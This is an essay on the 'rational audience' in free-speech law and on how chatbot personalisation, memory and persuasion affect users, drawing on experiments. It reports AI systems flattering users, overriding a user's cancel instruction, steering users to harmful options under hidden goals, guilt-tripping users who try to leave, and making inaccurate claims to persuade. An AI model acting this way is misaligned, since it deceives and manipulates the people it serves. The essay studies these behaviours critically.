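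Lidsky compares two later cases to show how much depends on the audience judges imagine. In *Posadas* (1986), the Court upheld Puerto Rico's ban on advertising legal casinos to its own residents. It accepted that advertising would lead residents to gamble more, which would harm their health, safety and welfare. Casinos could still advertise to tourists, whom the government wanted to gamble. In *44 Liquormart* (1996), the Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising alcohol prices, which the state had defended as a way to keep prices high and drinking low. The leading opinion rejected the "offensive assumption" that people would respond irrationally to the truth, and pointed out that the state could tax alcohol instead. The judges had changed what they were willing to assume about the audience, though people in Rhode Island were no more rational than people in Puerto Rico.

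Both cases involved truthful advertising, so neither implies that a company may mislead customers because customers are rational. A rational customer has more use for the truth than a credulous one. Lidsky herself notes that forcing companies to disclose information does not compromise autonomy the way withholding it does, although the government still decides which facts deserve attention.

In *The Disembodied First Amendment*, Cortez and Sage (2023) argue that courts have moved away from the original reason for protecting commercial speech, which was to serve human consumers and listeners. Companies now invoke free speech against warning labels and disclosure rules. If courts returned to the original reason, as Cortez and Sage want, a company could hardly use free speech to defend hiding a commission from the listener.

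### Evidence against the rational audience

Lidsky concedes that psychology contradicts the rational audience model in some everyday settings. One of her examples is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two per cent chose to save 200 for certain. When the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, 78 per cent chose the gamble. The wording alone had reversed the majority's preference. Lidsky adds that education does not remove this tendency.

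Other studies cast doubt on the assumption that more information is better. In one, shoppers who could taste 24 kinds of jam bought a jar 3 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for those who could taste six. Lidsky argues that relevant information improves decisions and irrelevant information makes them worse, but under the rational audience model, people have to work out for themselves which is which.

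She replies that people rely on mental shortcuts because these usually work, and that officials and experts have the same biases as everyone else and may have interests of their own. She adds that groups can reach good decisions even when individuals do not, because errors cancel out when many people judge independently.

The reply about groups is the least convincing. As Lidsky acknowledges in a footnote, errors cancel out only if they are random, and cognitive biases push people in the same direction. If a description leads most people to prefer a gamble, averaging their answers will not remove the effect. Her point about officials is stronger, but it counts against some safeguards more than others. A regulator with ordinary biases might do badly at deciding which political arguments citizens should hear but still be able to check whether a company disclosed a payment.

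### Why keep the ideal?

Lidsky's main case for assuming a rational audience does not depend on whether audiences are actually rational. Her first reason is practical. If judges had to measure how speech actually affected people, lawsuits would become slow and expensive, and speakers would keep quiet to avoid them. Courts already struggle with this kind of measurement in trademark cases, where they must decide whether consumers are likely to confuse two brands. Each side hires experts who contradict the other side's, and one court had to decide whether 7.6 per cent was an "appreciable" number of confused buyers.

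She next appeals to democracy, arguing that if citizens cannot judge political speech, they cannot govern themselves either. She admits this is circular, since democracy assumes rational citizens and free speech is supposed to help produce them. But a state that lets people choose their government cannot easily tell them they are unfit to hear political arguments.

The model also lets speakers use irony and exaggeration without being held responsible for every misreading. When a newspaper reported that people at public meetings had called a developer's negotiating position "blackmail", the Supreme Court held that even a careless reader would understand that nobody was accusing him of a crime. Lidsky hopes that the model will encourage people to become better readers, much as negligence law holds everyone to the standard of a reasonable person, even people who struggle to meet it. But the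 negligence standard protects other people from someone's carelessness, whereas a listener who is less rational than the model assumes may be the one who gets hurt.

Her last reason is distrust of government. American states once required voters to pass literacy tests, supposedly to ensure they could vote intelligently, and white officials used the tests to exclude Black citizens. The government also has great power to spread its own message. If it could silence its critics by claiming they might mislead the public, it would have a second way to dominate debate. This is a strong reason to be wary of any official who decides which political opinions are too persuasive for citizens to hear.

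However, Lidsky defends the rational audience only for core speech. She says that behavioural economics probably should influence how governments regulate economic markets. So her article offers little help to someone who objects to regulating the nurse's chatbot, which was selling a course, and much more to someone who objects to government restrictions on what a chatbot may tell people about an election.

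### Description and norm

The claim that audiences are rational can be a description of how people behave or a norm for how courts and governments should treat them. Experiments can refute the description, but they cannot refute the norm by themselves because a norm does not predict what anyone will do. For example, courts presume that defendants are innocent because wrongful convictions are very bad and prosecutors are powerful, so they would have no reason to stop if a study found that most defendants were guilty. Likewise, Lidsky can accept everything Tversky and Kahneman found and still want judges to treat citizens as rational.

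Evidence can still matter to a norm, because people usually defend norms partly with factual claims. Lidsky's hope that the model will improve public debate could prove false, and her worry about the burden of measuring audience effects would weaken if measurement became easy and reliable. Evidence may also show that the norm does more harm than its defenders supposed. We would still have to judge whether the benefits justify the harm, which experiments cannot determine.

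Defenders of the norm cannot use it as evidence that people are safe. The efficacy argument is that users in fact resist unwanted influence, and a court's decision to treat them as if they did does not support that claim. The norm is more useful to the respect argument, since it may be right to presume that adults are competent without testing them. But the respect argument also includes the factual claim that users chose the influence they received. Presuming that the nurse is competent does not establish that she knew about the commission.

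### Chatbots and the rights of listeners

American courts have not yet settled how free-speech law applies to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most claims proceed in a suit against Google and Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) reports that the court was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, and that the case later settled. He thinks much of this output deserves protection.

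*Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) argues that a chatbot does not mean anything by its words, so generative AI has no speaker and produces no speech. It concludes that users generally have a weak right to receive the output or none at all. This conclusion is hard to accept if free speech exists partly for audiences. Someone who reads an accurate explanation of a new tax law may benefit just as much whether a person or a machine wrote it. *The Listener's First Amendment* therefore argues that the right to receive AI output should make courts examine restrictions on it closely, even if the machine is not a speaker.

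TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also argues for First Amendment protection, on the grounds that "We protect speech precisely because it is powerful". The efficacy argument starts from the opposite premise, that speech has little power over active users, and concludes that regulation is unnecessary. Both arguments can lead to opposition to safeguards, but someone who defends speech because it is powerful cannot also assume that it will harm nobody.

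Listeners' interests can also support safeguards. In a 2025 talk, the legal scholar Inyoung Cheong argued that users have a right to information that does not distort their thinking, according to *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* (2025), published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Cheong's *Conversational AI and Human-Centered First Amendment* (2026) develops a legal argument for this view. She distinguishes institutions that exist to promote their convictions from organisations that manage discourse without a viewpoint of their own, and puts most chatbot companies in the latter group. In her view, the government can require such companies to be transparent and reduce harm without burdening anyone's freedom of expression. She wants the law to centre on the individual's cognitive freedom.

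Cheong's approach fits the nurse's case well, because the nurse has an interest in knowing about the commission and the company is not expressing a conviction by hiding it. The approach is riskier when officials have to decide what counts as distorted thinking. A government might claim that a chatbot that criticises it is distorting users' thinking, and Lidsky's reasons for distrust would apply in full. A rule that companies must disclose commissions gives officials much less room to do this, because they can enforce it without deciding what anyone ought to believe.

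## What does AI personalisation change about the user's choice?

Television viewers all choose from the same schedule. A viewer can see what she is turning down, and can ask a neighbour the next day whether the film on the other channel was any good. Hutmacher and Appel, in *The Psychology of Personalization in Digital Environments*, make a similar point about printed newspapers. A reader may skip an article, but it stays on the page, whereas a personalised news site can remove it before she knows it exists.

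Hutmacher and Appel distinguish personalisation, which the system initiates, from customisation, which the user initiates. A user who tells a chatbot to keep its answers short has customised it. If the chatbot starts giving short answers because she stopped replying to long ones, it has personalised them. The distinction matters for the argument that people choose the influence that comes with a medium, because she clearly chose the setting she changed but may not know about an adjustment the system made for her.

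### The personalisation loop

The loop starts when the user states a need. The nurse types that she is tired of hospital work and asks what she could retrain as. She sees everything she writes and can leave out whatever she likes. At this point she has more control than a television viewer, who cannot ask a channel for a programme about her own career. She also reveals more about herself than the viewer, whose choice of channel shows her taste in programmes but not whether she is worried about the rent.

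The system infers the user's traits and current state from the conversation and stored data. For example, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reproduces a prompt that instructs a language model to list stable facts about the user, such as habits, goals and communication style, including facts the user only implied. The model must give each fact a confidence score and include even "very speculative but plausible" guesses.

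Commercial chatbots save some of what they learn about users as memories, notes that carry over to later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of them without an explicit request. The study identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so it may have missed some that were phrased differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share for 7,051 memory updates. About half the memories in the first study contained psychological information, such as a note that the user fears failure, particularly when making major career decisions. A chatbot could use such a note to advise the nurse more carefully or to sell her a course.

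Users can view and delete the memories listed on an assistant's memory page, and OpenAI's help page tells them, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested this control in June and July 2026 by having two fictional people, with unusual personal details that would be hard to guess, chat with five commercial assistants. ChatGPT's memory page showed 40 per cent of the details, but ChatGPT revealed 71 per cent when asked specific questions. The gap averaged 21 percentage points across the five assistants, though Claude had none. After the researchers deleted everything, ChatGPT still disclosed details in 27 per cent of direct tests, compared with less than 1 per cent for Gemini and Claude. The figures for any one assistant are rough because the study used only two fictional users.

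AI systems are also limited in how well they can infer a user's personality. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), systems that inferred the trait from the conversation improved about 40 per cent as much as when researchers told them the trait. They adapted well to extraverts but hardly at all to introverts. A reserved user may therefore get replies based on a poor picture of her and would have trouble finding this out. A broadcaster in 1980 knew much less about any one viewer, usually little more than which sorts of people watched which programmes.

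Next, the system chooses what to say, in what tone and when. It might stress job security, sound warm, and bring up the course just after the nurse says she can't face another winter of night shifts. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system can adjust its strategy to the user's replies in real time, and that over a long interaction it can persuade in steps too small to notice. The nurse doesn't see which notes shaped the reply or what the chatbot would have told someone else.

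Stored data can change the substance of a reply as well as its style. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students and asked several models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without a memory profile of each student. With the profile, sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) rose by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and counted only agreement that the context made inappropriate, such as endorsing a false claim. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems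 than in models that read the earlier conversations directly, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts the memories.

A system can also give too much weight to what a user used to want. In an experiment reported in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), an assistant was told to cancel an arrangement but relied on its history with the user and wrote a letter suspending it. Seventy-five per cent of participants sent the letter. Some may have decided that suspension was wiser, but 11 of those who sent it still said they wanted to cancel. When the assistant objected openly instead, users could at least see that there was a disagreement. Fewer of them completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

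The nurse may then ask a follow-up question, press a thumbs-up button or close the window. She probably doesn't know which of these actions the company records as a sign of success. Television viewers send signals too, and Bauer's obstinate audience influenced broadcasters by refusing to watch. But broadcasters responded by changing a programme for everybody, so viewers could see the change and complain about it together.

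The loop is complete when the user's reaction affects later replies. This can happen immediately within a conversation, and a saved memory can make the effect last into the next month. Reactions can also be used in training, which changes the system for other users. In the usual method, described in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers train a "preference model" to predict which replies people prefer, then use its scores as a reward when they train the chatbot. Developers now also use other training material, such as examples generated from written principles, but human feedback remains important. The nurse can withhold her thumbs-up, but if she gives it, she cannot see what it changed.

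### An early map of persuasive mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues list personalisation as one of six mechanisms by which generative AI persuades people. They compiled the list from existing research and workshops with academics, and call it a starting point. They also ranked the mechanisms by their risk of "process harm", which is damage to a person's decision-making, whatever the person decides. The features they list also make it possible to sort the mechanisms by whether they need information about the user, though El-Sayed and colleagues did not do this.

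| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm | Does it depend on personalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | False expertise, posing as a human | Higher | No |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, threats, gaslighting | Higher | No, but knowing what a person fears makes them more effective |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, mirroring | Intermediate | Partly: mirroring needs information about the user, politeness does not |
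| Anthropomorphism | A human name, simulated feelings | Intermediate | No |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, leaving out relevant facts | Intermediate | No, but a system can choose defaults and omissions to suit the user |
| Personalisation | Adapting to preferences, views or mood | Lower | Yes, by definition |

Personalisation ranks lowest because fitting a good argument to a listener does not damage her judgement. A traveller in a hurry has reason to care about a train's speed, and one worried about the climate has reason to care about its emissions. El-Sayed and colleagues add that personalisation can make the more harmful mechanisms work better. The nurse's chatbot combines several mechanisms when it leaves out the commission and then reassures her in the way most likely to stop her asking about money. Rating each mechanism separately understates the risk of such a combination.

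### Serving a preference or changing it

The expectancy-value formula shows why it is hard to tell whether personalisation has served a user. A system can attract her either by suiting her existing beliefs (b) and evaluations (e) or by changing them.

Suppose the nurse wants advice that leaves her sure of her decision. The scores below are invented and use the same scales as before.

| What happens | b | e | b × e |
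|---|---|---|---|
| She starts using the chatbot | 0.6 | +2 | 1.2 |
| The chatbot gets better at helping her decide, and she notices | 0.9 | +2 | 1.8 |
| The chatbot exaggerates how much it helps, and she believes it | 0.9 | +2 | 1.8 |
| Months of confident answers make her less tolerant of doubt | 0.6 | +3 | 1.8 |

The chatbot becomes equally attractive to her in the last three rows, but it becomes more useful to her only in the second row. A company that tracks how often she returns would see the same increase in all three. Asking her about b and e separately would at least reveal the change in her values.

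Even then, the change in e would not show that anything had gone wrong. Teachers and friends change what people value, often for the better, and the nurse might be glad to have become more decisive.

Mansell and Steinmueller (2022), in *Denaturalizing Digital Platforms*, argue that the usual economic defence of personalisation ignores that it may change what people want. The defence assumes that people already have preferences and that their clicks reveal them, so more data means a better match between people and products. Behavioural economics drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. If preferences can change, a large company has reason to spend money on influencing them, and the clicks that seem to reveal a preference may partly result from that spending.

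### What a system learns from approval

A company cannot easily observe whether a user is better off, so it may choose replies based on something it can observe, such as approval. In this toy example, which uses invented figures, 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether their plan to change careers is realistic. The chatbot can flatter them or give an accurate assessment. Immediate approval means pressing thumbs-up straight away, and reflective endorsement means approving of the reply after considering it in light of the relevant facts.

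| Reply | Immediate approval | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 75% | 40% |
| Accurate | 60% | 70% |

A system that selects replies by user approval gives the flattering reply. That reply gets 750 thumbs-up instead of 600, but the number of people who would endorse it on reflection falls from 700 to 400. The company's log contains 1,000 purposeful requests and 750 expressions of satisfaction, so it looks like a record of active users getting what they came for. The log is accurate, but it omits reflective endorsement because nobody asked users about the reply later.

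The system could do better while still giving weight to approval. Suppose it scores each reply by a weighted average of its approval and endorsement percentages, with weight w on approval. The flattering reply scores higher only if 75w + 40(1 − w) is greater than 60w + 70(1 − w). This requires w to be more than two-thirds, so approval must count for more than twice as much as endorsement.

Now suppose the system can tell users apart. Half of them approve of flattery 90 per cent of the time and accuracy 50 per cent, while the other half approve of flattery 60 per cent of the time and accuracy 70 per cent. The averages are the same as before. A personalised system that chooses replies by approval flatters the first half and is accurate with the second, which raises approval to 80 per cent. If endorsement rates are the same in both halves, endorsement also rises, from 40 to 55 per cent, because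 half the users now get the accurate reply. But the system still flatters the users who like flattery most. If it chose replies by endorsement, everyone would get the accurate reply, and endorsement would be 70 per cent.

Real preferences for flattery are often weaker than in this toy example, which describes a danger in some conversations rather than what people generally want. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons between chatbot replies. Preferred replies were somewhat more agreeable on average, but ties were the most common result, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. It also varied with who was judging. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, judges on Chatbot Arena, an open website, clearly favoured the more agreeable reply, while judges in a five-country project slightly favoured the less agreeable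 one.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for this danger in about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service, from one week in December 2025. They considered people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements were not authentically their own, or their actions did not fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's theory that the intelligence services are following them, call a user's partner a narcissist, or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

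One AI model removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". When checked against human ratings, over 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level. Software grouped and summarised similar conversations so the researchers did not have to read private messages.

Severe potential for distortion was rare. In its own summary, Anthropic puts it at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

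At such low rates, small errors matter. If the model wrongly gave one ordinary conversation in 2,000 a severe rating for distorted beliefs, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They found signs that a user had adopted and acted on a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions that did not fit the user's values in 0.018 per cent. They think these figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they could detect it only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation.

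Most of these users were active. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", but few challenged the answers. Anthropic concludes that people were "voluntarily ceding" their agency and that Claude went along with it. That may be so, but a person who asks for a verdict on her marriage has not agreed to receive an overconfident answer.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to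 act on them still gave high ratings. Someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to regret acting on it or to try to correct the mistake.

This resembles the toy example, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because people chose whether to give a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Someone in distress may also be grateful for any reply at all. The researchers then tested whether a preference model would reproduce the pattern. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. So training on this model's scores would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have fixed it either.

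The study shows that people can ask for advice and rate the replies highly even when those replies leave them worse informed. It cannot show how much memory or profiling contributed, because it looked at conversations one at a time and did not compare personalised replies with unpersonalised ones.

### How personalisation can support agency

Personalisation can also help people govern their own choices. If the nurse searches for courses and finds 200, she may give up or pick one from the first page. A chatbot that remembers her night shifts and savings can cut the list to the six she could attend and afford. Hutmacher and Appel argue that removing irrelevant options can support autonomy and competence, because it frees people to concentrate on what interests them.

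Leaving all the adjustments to users has drawbacks too. In *Responsible Personalisation*, a framework for personalised robots, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) note that customisation takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill to change the settings. A rule that allowed only customisation would therefore most benefit people who are already good with computers.

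Some help has to be personal to be useful. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes teaching systems that adapt a course to the learner's profile. A tutor who knows that a pupil keeps confusing speed with acceleration can explain that point again and skip the rest. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that fitting sound reasons to a listener can even be a responsibility. If someone with a history of burnout asks whether to take a break from work, an answer that takes the history into account is better. Even Sharma and colleagues think a model that remembers a user's values might be less likely to lead her away from them.

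Personalisation does not always narrow what people see. Hutmacher and Appel cite British data in which people who got their news from personalised platforms encountered more varied sources than people who chose their own, who often went only to the BBC. The additional sources were also more partisan, so variety did not guarantee better information.

These are good reasons not to treat personalisation as a harm in itself. But Hutmacher and Appel say the benefits depend on users being able to see how the personalisation works and take an active part in it. When people don't know what a system has filtered out or why, the filtering may frustrate the need for autonomy it could have served. The nurse has good reason to welcome a list of six courses if the chatbot tells her it removed those with daytime classes and lets her put them back. If it also removed the courses that pay no commission, she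 needs to know that too, because the list would look just as convenient.

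## How far do people resist AI persuasion in experiments?

A researcher who only watched the nurse enrol on a course could not tell how much the chatbot had influenced her, because she might have picked it anyway. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides what the chatbot will try to achieve, randomly assigns people to that chatbot or a comparison group, and sees where each group ends up. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calls such trials the gold standard. She reasons that software can pick out arguments that look persuasive, but how well they work depends on who reads them and what that person already thought.

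If the efficacy argument is right, active users will resist influence they do not want. Experiments are good for measuring how much people change, but few measure whether people wanted to change.

### Persuasion by facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports by far the largest study, three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with one of 19 AI models that researchers had told which position to argue for, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

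On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points further than in the control group, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but they typically stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. When the researchers contacted people again a month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so evidence from broadcasts and leaflets may overstate how well people resist a chatbot.

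The researchers tried eight sets of instructions. A model told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while one told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion did less well. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, was less effective than just telling the model to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

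Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. The researchers tested it in several ways, such as giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, or training it on data that included age, gender and party. This is good evidence that a short political profile does not let an AI system control its reader. It is weaker evidence about the nurse's chatbot, which has months of her conversations. The unpersonalised models also responded to whatever participants typed, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a profile to a conversation that was already adaptable.

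Training made more difference. In one test, the researchers had a small, freely available model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly what a much larger commercial model achieved. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. How much people resist therefore depends partly on developers' choices. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before.

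Making the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. The researchers used AI models to check 466,769 claims, compared a sample of the ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, and found 81 per cent of the claims accurate. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

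One can read these results as good news about the audience, because people responded more to facts than to stories or moral appeals, as we would hope rational citizens would. A person who hears ten relevant facts she did not know has some reason to change her mind.

On a less flattering reading, participants responded to the appearance of reasons. They could hardly check 25 claims in nine minutes, and the model would have produced claims for whatever position the researchers gave it. AISI's own summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, notes that the results do not show that inaccurate claims persuade people more than accurate ones, and suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of good ones. But the results also do not show that inaccurate claims persuade people *less*, as they would if people judged the evidence well. In the most direct test, the researchers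 told a model to make information up, and it persuaded people about as well as before. The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Both readings are partly right. People usually have good reason to take a human speaker who cites many specific facts more seriously, because the speaker has to work to find them and risks embarrassment if they are wrong. An AI model can produce them instantly and has no reputation to lose in the conversation. So participants may have followed a reasonable rule in a setting where it works badly. This supports the claim that users are active and pay attention to reasons, but counts against the stronger claim that they can tell good reasons from bad ones.

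### An adviser with a hidden goal

Participants in the political experiments could see which side the chatbot supported, whereas the nurse thinks hers is acting in her interest. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to hers. Its 233 participants received either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to deal with criticism at work. Each decision came with a description of a person's needs and four options. One option suited those needs, and the other three were harmful in some way, such as a tracker with a low price but an expensive subscription.

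Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The neutral agent tried to help. A second agent had secret instructions to steer people towards one of the harmful options, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Share of decisions or participants | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
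| Financial: changed to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: changed to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: changed to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: changed to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Financial: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Financial: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

The abstract gives the rate of harmful financial changes with the neutral agent as 35.8 per cent, but the results section gives 28.3 per cent. Even using the higher figure, the hidden goal raised the rate by more than 25 percentage points.

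These effects are large, and they bear directly on rationality because participants knew what the person in each scenario needed and still moved away from the option that met those needs. But the study's design gives reasons to doubt that effects would be this large elsewhere. The needs belonged to an imaginary person, and participants risked no money of their own. The products had no brand names, so nobody could draw on experience of a company. The study also had no group that decided without an AI, so the gap between the agents combines the benefit of honest advice with the damage of dishonest advice. All three agents knew the participant's personality traits, so the study cannot show what personalisation contributed.

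A much bigger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), reports nine experiments carried out for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. The rest read a set of flip cards that also favoured one side. This comparison was more demanding because it tested whether a conversation influenced people more than one-sided reading did.

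The researchers measured actions as well as beliefs, for instance whether participants would sign a petition or give up part of a bonus of about three dollars. The results varied with the topic:

- **Investments.** Both versions of the AI changed more people's beliefs than the cards did, and persuaded more of them to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy.
- **Public policy.** Both versions changed more beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many people donated.
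- **Health.** The version told not to deceive was *less* likely than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs. The version told to manipulate was more likely to reverse them.

The health result shows that people do not simply accept whatever a chatbot tells them. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable than the chatbots on other topics, and the health cards, which presented reviews from a focus group, were unusually effective. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so treating any of these figures as a measure of people's general resistance would be unwise.

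Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because they could not tell whether manipulation or ordinary argument had changed someone's mind. They suggest that talking about investments may have helped people engage with the technical details. Both funds were reasonable choices for some investors, so unlike in Sabour's study, switching was not necessarily a mistake.

In both studies, manipulative tactics usually added little to a chatbot's influence. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate contained a tactic such as appealing to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8 per cent from the other version, but the two versions usually changed about as many minds. Sabour and colleagues found that a chatbot with a hidden goal was little more influential when it was also given a list of tactics. A chatbot that recommends the course that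 pays its operator may therefore influence the nurse without frightening or flattering her. Neither study included a chatbot that disclosed its goal, so we cannot tell how much the secrecy contributed.

Some tactics may have backfired. In Akbulut's study, people were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely when the AI vilified another group. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. A chatbot may also appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

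### When people try to leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each app, exchanging four pairs of messages before saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye were attempts to keep the user there, for instance by making her feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced no such replies.

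The researchers then had 1,161 Americans talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and send it a goodbye message. The chatbot gave one of six replies. Participants could then leave by clicking a button and confirming, or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people only read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
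|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People who were told there was "one more thing" stayed because they were curious, while the other replies made some people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had pretended to hold them by the arm.

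The effect is easy to exaggerate. De Freitas and colleagues describe it as up to 14 times more engagement, but the added time was little more than a minute. It is also polite to wait to hear one more thing, and the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have been in a hurry. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that chatbots can influence people in ways they do not want, because so many participants said they intended to leave and then said so again. The evidence is more about autonomy than rationality, though a person might well be content to have spent a minute satisfying her curiosity.

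People rated the most effective reply as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell, but the last column of the table shows that it did not make them more inclined to leave the app. This undermines a common defence of the active audience, that users punish companies that treat them badly. A company that used this reply would probably see people stay longer and notice no loss of customers, unlike a broadcaster facing Bauer's obstinate audience.

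Single-session experiments cannot show how months of using AI companions affect people. Gausen reports that in AISI's longer studies, people sought AI companionship more while enjoying it less. People became most attached to AI systems that showed moderate rather than high levels of relationship-seeking behavior.

This pattern is hard to explain with uses and gratifications theory. According to the expectancy-value formula, a user who finds a companion less enjoyable should expect less of it and be less inclined to return. LaRose's account of habit fits better, because a person who returns out of habit does so without considering what she expects to get.

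However, enjoyment is only one of the gratifications people seek. Someone who is grieving might rely on an AI companion more each week for comfort while finding it less fun. People also keep up friendships and exercise routines that they enjoy less than they did at first. So the pattern alone does not show that users had lost any autonomy.

### Feeling influenced and being influenced

In Sabour's study, most people who received harmful advice found the adviser helpful. Two experiments from 2026 looked more closely at how people's opinions of an AI adviser relate to its effect on them.

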